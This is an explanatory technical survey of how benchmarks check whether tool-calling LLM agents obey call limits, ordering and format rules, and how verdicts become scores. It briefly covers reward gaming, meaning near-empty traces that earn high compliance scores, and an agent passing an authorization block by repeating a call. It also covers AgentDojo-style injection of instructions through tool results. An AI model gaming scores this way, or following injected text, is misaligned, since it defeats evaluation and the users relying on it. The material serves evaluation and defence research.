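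| Level | Longest correct trace (approximate) | Call budget | Budget divided by calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |

The harder levels therefore have longer procedures and leave less room for mistakes. The budget only determines when the run has to stop, so an agent that makes one extra call to `tool_b` is well within its budget but breaks the rule on the exact number of calls.

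### Artificial rules and forbidden alternatives

CCTU's method can produce rules that serve no purpose. The minimum of three rounds in the election case came from one model's unsuccessful guesses, and no user would want it. The reviewers caught that one, but their job was to remove contradictions and unreasonable settings, so they could still leave in a rule that was reasonable but useless.

Many of CCTU's ordering rules may be redundant as well. The pipeline adds them only to tasks in which at least one sub-question depends on another. In the monument case, an agent that gets every fact from a tool, as instructed, will follow the ordering rule without trying. An order that only a policy requires, such as `verify_user` before `book_trip`, is a better test of whether an agent obeys ordering rules.

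AgentLTL's method has the opposite problem, because rules that describe one correct run can forbid others. Suppose that in the reference trajectory for the trip task, the agent makes both searches, verifies the user, and then books. A rule based on the full sequence would fail an agent that verified the user first, though that order is just as good and arguably safer.

This is easier to defend in Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, because the prompt spells out the procedure. Many runs that reach the right answer still fail the rules on the full sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of these checks. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many failures were skipped steps and how many were harmless changes of order.

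Exact counts would also cause trouble with less reliable tools. The arithmetic tools never time out, so the correct trace contains no retries. If a real service failed once, an agent that needed three results would have to make four calls, breaking a rule that requires exactly three. CCTU keeps failed attempts in the reference trajectory, so a limit based on that trajectory is more likely to leave room for a retry.

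Benchmark designers could reduce both risks by collecting several correct runs that take different routes. If a rule rejects one of these runs, the designers would have to justify it with a policy or a data dependency, or drop it. This takes more work than using a single run, and people still have to decide which policies matter. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their own method would require similar effort outside the benchmark, where no program generates the correct trace and experts in the field would have to write the rules by hand.

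## Checking constraints during a run and afterwards

A validator, the program that checks whether an agent obeyed its constraints, can work during the run or after it. CCTU's validator checks every model output before any tools run. AgentLTL can check calls as the agent proposes them or check a finished trace. A check during the run can stop a forbidden call, but it also changes what the agent does next.

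### From a sentence to a verdict

In CCTU's case about the monument and the telephone, the agent may call `philosopher_concept_identifier` at most once. Ye and colleagues turn a sentence like this into a verdict in five steps:

1. A model writes the rule in English. The rule goes into the agent's instructions and also to the model that prepares the check.
2. Qwen3-32B extracts the content of the rule. It receives the rule, a summary of the case's constraints and the names of the tools. For this rule, it should return `{"max_calls_per_tool": {"philosopher_concept_identifier": 1}}`.
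3. A piece of Python code called a handler loads these settings. Each type of constraint has its own handler.
4. After each model output, the handlers compare the output and the log of earlier rounds with the rules. If everything complies, the software runs the tools or accepts the final answer.
5. If something doesn't comply, the software adds an error message to the conversation.

For most rules, the extraction model only fills in numbers and tool names. Rules about the format and content of the answer vary too much for that, so the model writes a new Python function for each one. The function must return a pass or fail and an explanation detailed enough for the agent to correct its answer.

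Errors can enter at each step. An English rule may have two meanings, and the extracted settings may not record which one the author intended. The list `["search_flights", "search_hotels"]` is the same whether the agent must call the two tools together every time or only once. The handler then applies one meaning to every case.

The agent and the validator also use separate copies of the rule. When reviewers changed the Egypt election case from a minimum of three rounds to a maximum of three, the validator's settings had to change too. Otherwise the agent would have followed the new rule while the validator enforced the old one. This is one reason to review the code as well as the text.

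The extraction prompts also have defaults that could hide a mistake. The model must enter infinity if a rule has no stated maximum and zero if it has no stated minimum. If the model finds no clear order between tools, it must return an empty list. These defaults are sensible for rules with only one bound or no order, but if the model overlooks a limit, the settings are still valid and the handler never reports a violation. Every agent then passes that check, so there is no failed run to investigate. To catch such errors, benchmark designers could run each handler on one trace that should pass and one that should fail.

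Even a correct verdict can come with a misleading message, such as CCTU's "one of" message about simultaneous calls.

### What a validator can know before the run ends

A bad prefix is a partial trace that no continuation can repair. Elkoussy and Perez use this idea to decide which rules AgentLTL can enforce during a run. A rule κ is enforceable if there is a partial trace τ_pre such that, for every continuation τ_ext:

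τ_pre followed by τ_ext violates κ

Suppose an agent may not call `book_trip` until it has called `verify_user`. A trace that starts with `book_trip` has broken this rule, whatever calls follow.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes four verdicts for a rule on a partial trace: satisfied for now, violated for now, permanently satisfied and permanently violated. A rule requiring at least three searches is violated for now until the third search, when it becomes permanently satisfied. A rule allowing at most three is satisfied for now unless the agent makes a fourth search, which permanently violates it.

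The table applies this distinction to the main types of constraint. "End" means the end of the run.

| Constraint | When a violation is certain | When compliance is certain |
|---|---|---|
| At most *m* calls | Call *m* + 1 | End |
| At least *m* calls | End | Call *m* |
| Exactly *m* calls | Call *m* + 1, or the end if there are too few | End |
| No B until an A | A call to B before any A | First A |
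| `Before(A, B)` in AgentLTL | B comes first, or the end if either call is missing | First B after an A |
| `InOrder` | End | Last call in the sequence |
| Every A needs a later B | End | End |
| At least one round has both A and B | End | First round with both |
| A and B always in the same round | End of a round with only one of them | End |
| At most *M* calls per round | Call *M* + 1 in a round | End |
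| At least *m* calls in some round | End | First round with *m* calls |

A validator can't check whether two tools are always called together until it has the whole round. If it examined calls one at a time, it could wrongly reject `search_flights` for appearing alone when `search_hotels` was next in the list. CCTU avoids this problem by checking complete model outputs.

Some violations of enforceable constraints can't be confirmed until the run ends. For example, AgentLTL's `BranchCalled` rule requires the agent to call one tool and avoid another. A call to the forbidden tool breaks the rule immediately, but the validator can confirm that the agent never called the required tool only at the end of the run.

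`InOrder` never has a bad prefix, because the agent can still make the whole sequence of calls later, however badly it starts. Yet Elkoussy and Perez report 62,811 interventions under the heading of full-sequence rules in one of their live settings, possibly because they put other rules under this heading too. In their sample output, it includes a rule that `tool_b` must come before `tool_d`, which does have a bad prefix.

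A run can also become impossible to repair before the agent has broken any rule. In round 1 of the trip run, the agent called `search_flights` alone. Suppose the limit of one call counts every attempt, and the rule on simultaneous calls requires at least one round with both searches. After round 1, the agent could still satisfy either rule, but not both, because a round with both searches would need a second call to `search_flights`.

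AgentLTL checks each rule separately, so it would not detect this problem until round 2. To detect it in round 1, a validator would have to work out after every call whether any remaining schedule could satisfy all the rules. Anyone writing a test case has to solve the same scheduling problem, but the validator's version changes after each call.

### Responding to a violation

CCTU responds to violations in five ways:

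| Response | Violation | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the call | Too many calls in total or in one round | Continue without the result |
| Disable the tool | Too many calls to that tool | Use other tools |
| Reject the call with a message | Wrong order, or a required simultaneous call is missing | Correct the calls and try again |
| Refuse to let the agent finish | Too few simultaneous calls, or an answer with the wrong length, format or content | Make the calls or rewrite the answer |
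| End the run | Too many rounds | Nothing |

Refusing to let the agent finish is especially useful for rules that a validator can't otherwise decide until the end of the run. If a required call is missing when the agent tries to answer, the validator can report it and the agent can still make the call, unless the agent has reached its limit on rounds.

Rejecting a call can also prevent an ordering violation that later calls could not undo. Suppose an agent must verify a customer before booking, but it tries to book first, gets an error, then verifies the customer and books. Its attempted calls break the ordering rule, while the calls that ran obey it. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether its ordering rules, as well as its call limits, apply to attempted or completed calls.

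AgentLTL lets a developer assign one of four responses to each rule:

- "Tolerate" records a warning and runs the call.
- "Block and warn" rejects the call and explains why. If the agent's very next call is identical, the software treats this as a deliberate override and runs it.
- "Soft block" rejects the call too, but ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts.
- "Hard stop" rejects the call and ends the run immediately.

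An override is useful if the rule might be mistaken, but it would suit an authorization rule poorly, because the agent could get past the rule by asking twice. Elkoussy and Perez point out that ending the run partway through a transaction can also leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, a travel-booking agent might have charged the customer but not yet made the booking.

Interventions change the run even when the agent completes the task. The error message affects everything the agent writes afterwards, and the agent may need more calls to recover. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests, "block and warn" added about 6 calls per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 10 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For most models, "soft block" reduced the number of calls or barely changed it, because it ended some runs early. The length of a trace checked during the run therefore depends partly on the validator.

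### The trip run under a live validator

A validator similar to CCTU's would have changed the trip run from the first round if it counted every attempted call, required the two searches to be in the same round every time, and required `verify_user` to be in an earlier round than `book_trip`.

In round 1, the agent calls `search_flights` alone. The validator raises the call count to its limit of one, then rejects the call because `search_hotels` is missing. The flight search never runs, so the agent doesn't find out that it has the wrong date.

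In round 2, the agent follows the error message and calls both tools. This obeys the same-round rule, but it is the second attempt at `search_flights`, so the validator rejects that call and disables the tool. The same-round rule also forbids searching for hotels alone, so after one rejected call the agent can no longer use either search tool.

Raising the limit to two wouldn't be enough. The agent would make its second attempt with the same wrong date, get the date error and have no attempts left. It would need a third attempt, although two were enough in the original run. A limit that allows for one failed search may be too low if a call is also rejected.

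A designer could avoid this by counting only the calls that the validator accepts. As with failed calls, the best choice depends on the purpose of the limit. A rejected call uses no tool resources, but it may show that the model planned its calls badly.

When only one call in a round breaks a rule, the validator also has to decide what to do with the others.

| Round | Call that breaks a rule | If the validator rejects only that call | If it rejects the whole round |
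|---|---|---|---|
| `search_flights`, `search_hotels` | `search_flights`, which is over its limit | The hotel search runs alone | Neither search runs |
| `verify_user`, `book_trip` | `book_trip`, which is too early | The verification runs, and the agent can book in the next round | The agent has to verify the customer again |

Rejecting one call is more efficient for the verification and booking, but for the searches it creates the situation that the same-round rule forbids. The consequences could be worse if an agent had to log each database change while making it. If the validator blocked the change but allowed the log entry, the log would contain a change that never happened.

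The CCTU paper contains evidence for both approaches. The handler for call limits attaches its error to one particular call, which suggests that the other calls could still run. But Ye and colleagues also write that the validator runs tools if the model's output complies and prompts the model to revise it if it doesn't, which suggests that the validator accepts or rejects the output as a whole.

This uncertainty affects how we interpret one of their examples. In the forest and satellite case, Seed-2.0-Pro had to call `academic_paper_finder` and `innovation_country_identifier` in the same round. After an error, it called only the first tool, reasoning that it had already used the second and "got Japan". Ye and colleagues describe this as a hallucination about an earlier state. But in the previous round the model had tried to look up the satellite, a step that depends on the country in this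 question. The model may therefore have obtained the country earlier, in a round where the other call failed or the validator rejected it. If so, it remembered correctly, and its mistake was treating an earlier call as enough to satisfy the same-round rule.

### How ContrAgent records events

Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, handles a rejected call differently. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace, updates its counters and checks the rules. If the call breaks a rule, ContrAgent removes it, so a rejected call shouldn't count towards a limit.

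Developers write ContrAgent's rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For example, a refund contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and require the agent to refund no more than the authorized amount. Separating the two lets a developer see whether a failure came from the agent or from the information it received.

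ContrAgent keeps a full history of events, but only the agent's actions have a position in the trace that it checks. A simple refund would look like this:

| Event | How ContrAgent records it |
|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Background information, with no position |
| The agent calls `check_policy` | Position 1 |
| The tool returns an approval | Added to the record at position 1 |
| The agent calls `issue_refund` | Position 2 |
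| The tool confirms the refund | Added to the record at position 2 |

This arrangement determines what "next" means. If a rule requires a refund to be the next step after a policy check, the agent in this example obeys it. The agent would break the rule if tool results had their own positions, because the next step after the policy check would then be the check's result.

ContrAgent checks the arguments of a call before the tool runs. For example, if the limit for a refund is $42 and the agent proposes $50, ContrAgent blocks the refund. It can check rules about the result only after the tool returns. It can then withhold the result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has done.

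If a rule requires an action at some later point, such as sending a confirmation after a refund, ContrAgent marks the action as pending. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any pending actions and records a failure if the agent still doesn't take them. If the action must come next, ContrAgent immediately prompts the agent to take it and rejects any other action.

Xiao and colleagues list the conditions that a contract can test, but none of them covers whether two calls share a round. In round 3 of the trip run, the model issued `verify_user` and `book_trip` together, but the two calls would still have different positions. A contract that only required `verify_user` to come first could therefore accept both. A safer contract would also require a successful verification result, as the Agent-C rule for these two tools does.

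ContrAgent keeps a simplified version of each rule and updates it after every call, so it doesn't have to reread the trace. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to book until it has verified the customer. A hotel search leaves this rule unchanged. A call to `verify_user` simplifies it to "true", because the agent can no longer break it. If the agent calls `book_trip` first, the rule simplifies to "false", and ContrAgent rejects the call.

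This method never falsely reports a permanent violation, but it can report a real one late. Suppose the remaining parts of a rule are "call `search_hotels` at some point" and "never call `search_hotels`". No continuation can satisfy both, but each part is still possible by itself, so the formula may not simplify to "false" until later. The advantage is that the time per check doesn't grow with the length of the trace. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

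They also ran ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with fixed procedures. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32% without ContrAgent. Success on permitted tasks barely changed, at 90% compared with 91%.

### Checking a finished trace

A validator that works only after the run can't prevent a harmful call, but its verdicts are easier to correct and compare. If developers find an error in its code, they can fix it and check the same traces again. An error in a live validator may have blocked correct calls and changed what agents did next, so developers may have to repeat the runs. Developers can also judge a finished trace under several definitions of a rule, as with the trip run, but for a live validator they have to choose one definition in advance.

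If every violation of a rule creates a bad prefix, as with a call limit, checking during the run and checking afterwards give the same verdict on the same trace. Xiao and colleagues prove this for contracts whose assumption holds. The two methods can still lead to different traces, because a live validator intervenes at the first violation.

Xiao and colleagues faced this problem when they tested ContrAgent on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results. They could replay each run accurately only until ContrAgent first blocked a call. They had no record of what the agent would have done next, so they counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. With this scoring, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%.

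They count every blocked attack as stopped, which is optimistic because the agent might have tried another harmful action. They also count every blocked task as failed, although the agent might have recovered and finished it, so their estimate of completed tasks is pessimistic.

Checks on finished traces can also reveal patterns of violations that a live validator would have interrupted. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs in which it achieved the right outcome. A live validator could have given the model the rule after its first violation, which might have changed those runs substantially.

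### Calls made inside scripts

A validator can check only the events that the surrounding software records, and Xiao and colleagues say they trust that software to report events faithfully. Events are especially likely to be missing when the model writes a script that calls several tools, because the log may contain only the call that ran the script.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary tool calls on 14 models. Each model was given a Python function for every tool and wrote a script that imported the functions it needed. The software then ran the script as a separate process. In one task, the model had to find the three most populous of seven invented countries. It wrote a single script, in one output, that looked up all seven at the same time and sorted the results.

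If the trip agent worked like this, it could write the following script, where `dates` contains three dates:

```
for date in dates:
    search_flights(date)
search_hotels(dates[0])
book_trip(customer)
verify_user(customer)
```

The verdict on this script depends on what the software logs.

| Rule | Log contains only the script | Log contains every inner call |
|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` at most once | Obeyed, with no calls | Broken, with three calls |
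| No `book_trip` until `verify_user` | Obeyed, with no booking | Broken |
| `Before(verify_user, book_trip)` | Broken, because both calls are missing | Broken, because the booking came first |
| Both searches always in the same round | Obeyed, with neither search | Obeyed, because the script takes one round |
| At most three calls per round | Obeyed, with one call | Broken, with six calls |

When the log contains only the outer call, the agent passes four of the five rules even though the validator has no record of any search or booking.

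Logging every call made inside a script corrects the call count, but rules about order and simultaneity still need new definitions. With ordinary calls, an authorization rule should require `verify_user` to come in an earlier round than `book_trip`. But a script can safely make both calls in the same round if it waits for the verification result and calls `book_trip` only if verification succeeded. A rule based on rounds would reject this, so the validator needs a record of the order in which the calls ran and what they returned.

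Similarly, "together" could mean that two calls belong to the same script or that they run at the same time. The trip script makes its searches one after another, while the script in the population task made its lookups concurrently. The log must include the start and finish times of each inner call to show whether the calls overlapped.

If a script fails, the log also has to show which calls ran before the failure. A syntax error prevents all the calls, but an error halfway through may come after several have run. Patel and colleagues count any script that fails as having made no correct calls. This is reasonable for testing whether the model can write a working script, but applying the same rule to a call limit could miss calls that had already cost money or changed data.

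Some older models often wrote faulty scripts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the characters `\n` instead of a new line, which caused syntax errors. GPT-4o got 81.9% of tasks right with ordinary calls and 55.0% with scripts. But 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6-Terra improved from 73.5% to 84.1%.

Scripts were most useful when a task needed very many calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks that needed up to 70, but failed every task that needed 100. With scripts, it made all 100 calls.

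Even a complete list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results. In another of Patel and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference tool, calculated the circumference itself, and passed its own figure to the next tool. The tools in this experiment only returned the arguments they received, so the script couldn't have got the figure from the first call. With a real tool, the same script would satisfy an ordering rule without using the result of the first call.

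Patel and colleagues read inner calls from the script's printed output. This is enough to measure whether a model can write the right calls, but a script could print a matching line without calling the tool, so it is safer to record each call in the software that runs the tool.

Anthropic provides a way for applications to check the tool calls a script makes while it runs. When a script calls one of the developer's tools, the script pauses and the application receives a separate tool call, with a `caller` field that identifies the script. The application can log each call, check it against the rules before running the tool, and return the result so the script can continue. When counting rounds, the validator should group these calls by script, because the application may receive several responses even though the model wrote only one script.

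## Turning verdicts into scores

A validator gives one verdict for each constraint, and the benchmark combines these verdicts into a score. It can require the agent to meet every constraint or give partial credit for the share met. Other benchmarks don't score individual constraints, and instead compare the whole trace with a correct one or check only the result. These methods can rank agents differently on the same runs.

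### All or nothing

CCTU gives each constraint one of three statuses. "Satisfied" means that the agent never broke it. "Soft-satisfied" means that the agent broke it at first and then corrected the mistake, and "unsatisfied" means that the agent broke it and never did. CCTU also records whether the agent solved each sub-question of the task. Ye and colleagues calculate two scores from these records:

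- Solve Rate (SR) is the share of cases in which the agent solves every sub-question and every constraint ends up satisfied or soft-satisfied.
- Perfect Solve Rate (PSR) is the share in which the agent solves every sub-question and every constraint is satisfied.

*N* is the number of cases, qᵢⱼ is the status of sub-question *j* in case *i*, and cᵢₖ is the status of constraint *k*. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

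SR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [every qᵢⱼ = solved, and every cᵢₖ = satisfied or soft-satisfied]

PSR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [every qᵢⱼ = solved, and every cᵢₖ = satisfied]

For example, if the validator rejects a booking as too early and the agent then makes the calls in the right order, the run can count towards SR but not PSR. The difference between the two scores is the share of cases that the agent solved only after correcting a violation. Which model comes first can depend on the score used. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR and GPT-5.2 the highest PSR.

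The soft-satisfied status makes the most sense for rules such as order or answer format, where the agent can redo the step. It is less clear for a call limit, because the count never goes down. An agent might attempt one call too many, get an error and finish the task without that call's result. The definition leaves open whether that agent has corrected its mistake.

All-or-nothing scores fall quickly as the number of rules grows. If an agent meets each of *k* independent rules with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With seven rules, each met 80% of the time, the agent meets all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). CCTU's cases contain between 4 and 12 types of constraint.

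| Independent rules | Each met 80% of the time | Each met 90% | Each met 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 7 | 21% | 48% | 70% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 54% |

These percentages cover only the rules, and the agent also has to solve the task.

Real rules are not independent. A model that loses track of its instructions may break several rules in the same run, which leaves more runs with no violations. If an agent meets each of seven rules in 80% of runs, the share of runs that meet all seven could be anything from 0% to 80%. A low PSR therefore doesn't show that a model usually ignores any particular rule.

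This way of scoring also treats every rule as equally important. An agent that omits the full stop at the end of its answer fails the case, just like one that reads private data without authorization. A pass is therefore easy to interpret, but a failure doesn't show which rule the agent broke or how serious the violation was.

### A weighted share

AgentLTL gives partial credit. Each rule κᵢ in a procedure *P* has a weight wᵢ, and the compliance score of a trace τ is:

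C(τ, *P*) = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez assign these weights to the six kinds of rule in their benchmark:

| Kind of rule | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|
| Full sequence of calls | 4 |
| Order of particular calls | 3 |
| Number of calls | 3 |
| Branching | 2 |
| Arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| Exact arguments | 1 |

The weight applies to each rule individually, so a kind of rule also has more influence if a task contains many of them. Rules on the order of particular calls accounted for 55–77% of the weight that models lost, although each one weighs less than a rule on the full sequence.

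Overlapping rules can also distort the score. Elkoussy and Perez publish the scored output for the task in which the agent processes three even numbers with `tool_b` and adds up the results. It lists six rules with a total weight of 17. One requires at least three calls to `tool_b`, and another requires at least three calls to the branch tools, `tool_b` and `tool_c`, combined. An agent that skipped one number would break both rules and score 11/17, or 0.65. An agent that mistakenly sent that number to `tool_c` instead would break only the first and score 14/17, or 0.82.

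Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their formal language doesn't determine the weights. They give exact arguments the lowest weight so that one early arithmetic mistake, which makes many later arguments wrong, doesn't bring the score close to zero. This is reasonable for a test of whether an agent follows a procedure, but a bank might prefer the opposite weights, since transferring the wrong amount is usually worse than checking two records in the wrong order.

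The trip run shows how much the score depends on definitions and weights. AgentLTL would give the call limit and the order rule a weight of 3 each. None of its six kinds covers calls in the same round, so the "equal weights" column below assumes 3 for that rule too. The next column is for a developer who cares mostly about authorization and gives the order rule 8 of 10 points and the other two rules 1 each.

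| Rules read strictly | Equal weights | Order rule worth 8 of 10 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Call limit | 0.67 | 0.90 | Fail |
| Order | 0.67 | 0.20 | Fail |
| Call limit and order | 0.33 | 0.10 | Fail |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | Fail |

A single trace can therefore get any score from lowest to highest. If all three rules were read strictly, the run would fail under both SR and PSR. The agent arguably corrected its lone flight search by making both searches in round 2, but never corrected the order of the verification and the booking. AgentLTL's output lists every rule's weight and verdict, so readers can recalculate the score with their own weights.

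Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing very little. An agent that makes no calls never exceeds a limit and never books for an unverified customer. If "together" means that neither search may appear without the other, the agent obeys all three trip rules and scores 1 for compliance. Elkoussy and Perez note that a model trained only to maximize compliance could learn to produce empty or nearly empty traces. On one simplified task with nested loops, a small model averaged 0.956 before any such training. They found that its very short traces satisfied the permissive rules without carrying out the loops. The task had only seven examples, but they show why correctness needs to be measured separately from compliance.

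### Comparing a trace with a reference trajectory

An evaluator who has no list of rules can compare the agent's trace with a known correct one. The comparison can be more or less demanding:

- An exact match requires the same calls in the same order and no others.
- An in-order match requires all the reference calls in the right order but allows other calls in between.
- An any-order match requires all the reference calls but ignores their order and any extra calls.
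- Edit distance measures the cheapest way to turn one trace into the other.

Elkoussy and Perez use edit distance as part of the reward when they train a model. Adding a call, removing one or replacing one with a call to a different tool adds 1 to the distance. Calling the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. In their example, the reference contains `tool_a` with x = 1, then `tool_b` with y = 2. The agent calls `tool_a` with x = 9, then `tool_c`, then `tool_b` with y = 2.

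A program can find the distance by filling in a table. D(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* reference calls with the first *j* calls the agent made:

D(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1 and D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + s

Here s is the cost of replacing one call with the other, which is 0 if they are identical.

| Reference calls matched | No agent calls | `tool_a`, x = 9 | then `tool_c` | then `tool_b`, y = 2 |
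|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `tool_a`, x = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| then `tool_b`, y = 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 1.5. The wrong argument adds 0.5 and the extra call to `tool_c` adds 1. The reward is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, while a perfect match gets 1. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so two unnecessary calls reduce the reward to 0.14 whether the procedure needs three calls or fifty.

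Suppose the reference for the trip task is `search_flights`, `search_hotels`, `verify_user`, `book_trip`, with the two searches in one round and each remaining call in its own round. The table compares three runs with this reference. In the second and third runs, we assume the agent also makes both searches in one round and each remaining call in its own round.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Edit distance | Reward |
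|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original trip run, with the repeated flight search | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0.37 |
| Verify first, then both searches, then book | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2 | 0.14 |
| Both searches, then book without verifying | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0.37 |

The second run obeys all three rules under every reading, but it gets the lowest reward. Edit distance counts moving a call as two edits, a removal and an insertion, but counts leaving it out as only one. It therefore penalizes the agent more for verifying the customer early than for never doing so.

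Like AgentLTL's full-sequence rules, a reference trajectory includes choices that nobody meant to require. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a test that requires four calls in an exact order, including a customer profile lookup. An agent that skipped an unnecessary profile lookup, or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, would fail even if it made the right change.

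*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares traces with references on a large scale, using more than 5,600 requests and 1,228 tools drawn from real web services in fields such as travel, finance and music. If the calls are independent, the reference is an unordered set, so the agent can make them in any order. If each call needs the previous one's output, the reference is a chain. The benchmark also excludes tools that duplicate each other, such as extra flight searches, which leaves fewer correct alternatives for the comparison to reject.

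Their exact match score compares only the names of the tools, and a separate score covers the arguments. "Inclusion" is the share of the reference tools that the agent called. When requests for independent calls were worded indirectly, Claude 3.7 called 55.4% of the reference tools on average but matched the whole set only 13.5% of the time. Neither score is ideal on its own, because an agent could get a perfect inclusion score by calling every available tool, and a single unnecessary lookup would prevent an exact match.

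On the same requests, GPT-5 mini gave the right final answer 38.0% of the time but had an exact match only 15.5% of the time, so in at least 22.5% of cases it reached the right answer with a different set of tools. In some of those cases, the different tools may have been just as good. In others, the model may have called the wrong tools and answered from memory, which He and colleagues note can happen. The benchmark doesn't state which tools the agent must use, so a failed match doesn't show which of these happened.

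### Grading only the outcome

If there are many good ways to complete a task, perhaps an evaluator should ignore the agent's steps and check the outcome. The strongest case for this is Thinkingbox, a test environment and benchmark from Microsoft and several universities. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each task starts with a known set of records and a simulated customer, who gives some details only if asked.

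In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to find the booking, add the request to it and close the support ticket with the right resolution. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. The agent must also tell the guest that the room is subject to availability. A language model checks this because there are many ways to say it. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have this kind of check on the final message.

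The verdict multiplies the results of all the checks, each of which is 0 or 1:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

This score is also all-or-nothing, but it applies to the results of the run instead of the calls. An agent that tells the guest it has added the request but leaves the field empty will fail. One that looks up the records in an unusual order, or recovers from a failed call, can still pass. If the agent creates a duplicate ticket or changes another guest's booking, the database will be wrong and the run will fail. In-order and any-order matching would miss this damage because they ignore extra calls.

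Outcome checks test what matters to the guest, who wants the request on the booking and has no reason to care which record the agent opened first. Designers don't have to anticipate every good sequence of calls, and they can't accidentally penalize one that is better than their own. Outcome checks can also enforce many policies. If a customer isn't eligible for a refund, the expected database contains no refund, so an agent that issues one fails without any rule about its calls. *Agent-Diff* (2026) also grades by changes in state, on 224 tasks that include scheduling, messaging and managing files.

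But Thinkingbox doesn't show that checking outcomes is enough for every task, because its designers removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's calls. They also removed requests with more than one defensible resolution, so the agent can choose how to complete a task but must reach the one accepted result. Microsoft itself accepts that calls matter when a task requires or prohibits a particular action.

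### What the final state leaves out

Suppose one agent verifies the customer and then books a trip, while another books without verifying. If the customer is genuine and verification leaves no record, both runs produce the same database and get the same outcome score, even though the second agent would have made the same booking for an impostor.

A benchmark could include some impostors, for whom the expected database has no booking. This would detect agents that skip verification but understate how often they do it. If one customer in ten is an impostor, an agent that never verifies anyone still gets 90% of the tasks right, although a validator that checks the trace would find a violation in every run.

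Repeating a task doesn't solve this problem either. Li, Ko and colleagues ran every task 20 times from the same starting records and found a good deal of luck in the results. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts overall, but in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. However, a genuine customer is genuine in every repeat, so an agent that skips the check can pass every time.

Calls that only read information also leave little trace in the final state. One agent might find a flight with a single search and another with fifty, and both would leave the same booking. An outcome check can't enforce a call limit unless the final state includes a record of usage. For the same reason, it can miss a breach of privacy. In the τ-bench run where the agent disclosed an order before confirming the customer's identity, the lookup changed nothing in the shop's records.

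The agent's final message to the customer can matter too, but it has no effect on the verdict in 477 of Thinkingbox's tasks. An agent could make the right change, tell the customer it had done something else and still pass. Li, Ko and colleagues accepted this limitation because using a language model as a judge would make the verdicts less consistent.

In practice, compliance with the rules is only loosely related to accuracy. Elkoussy and Perez averaged both for each of their seven models on each of their 12 templates, and found a correlation of 0.60 between the averages, so an evaluator who needs to know about both has to measure both. SR and PSR combine them in one number, so a failed case could mean a wrong answer, a broken rule or both. Reporting the outcome and the rule verdicts separately avoids this ambiguity, and lets the evaluator reserve rules for things that matter whatever the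 outcome, such as authorization, privacy and cost.

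## How often models break each kind of constraint

In CCTU, models often exceeded limits on the number of calls. In AgentLTL's benchmark, they usually made the right number of calls but often made them in the wrong order. The two benchmarks use different kinds of limits and ordering rules, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

### Results on CCTU

Ye and colleagues tested nine leading models from 2025 and early 2026. Each model attempted all 200 cases three times with extended reasoning ("thinking") on and three times with it off, and the table shows the average for each setting. PSR is the share of cases solved with no violation, and SR also includes cases in which the agent broke a rule and then corrected the mistake.

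| Model | PSR, thinking | PSR, non-thinking | SR, thinking | SR, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 10.7% | 7.0% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
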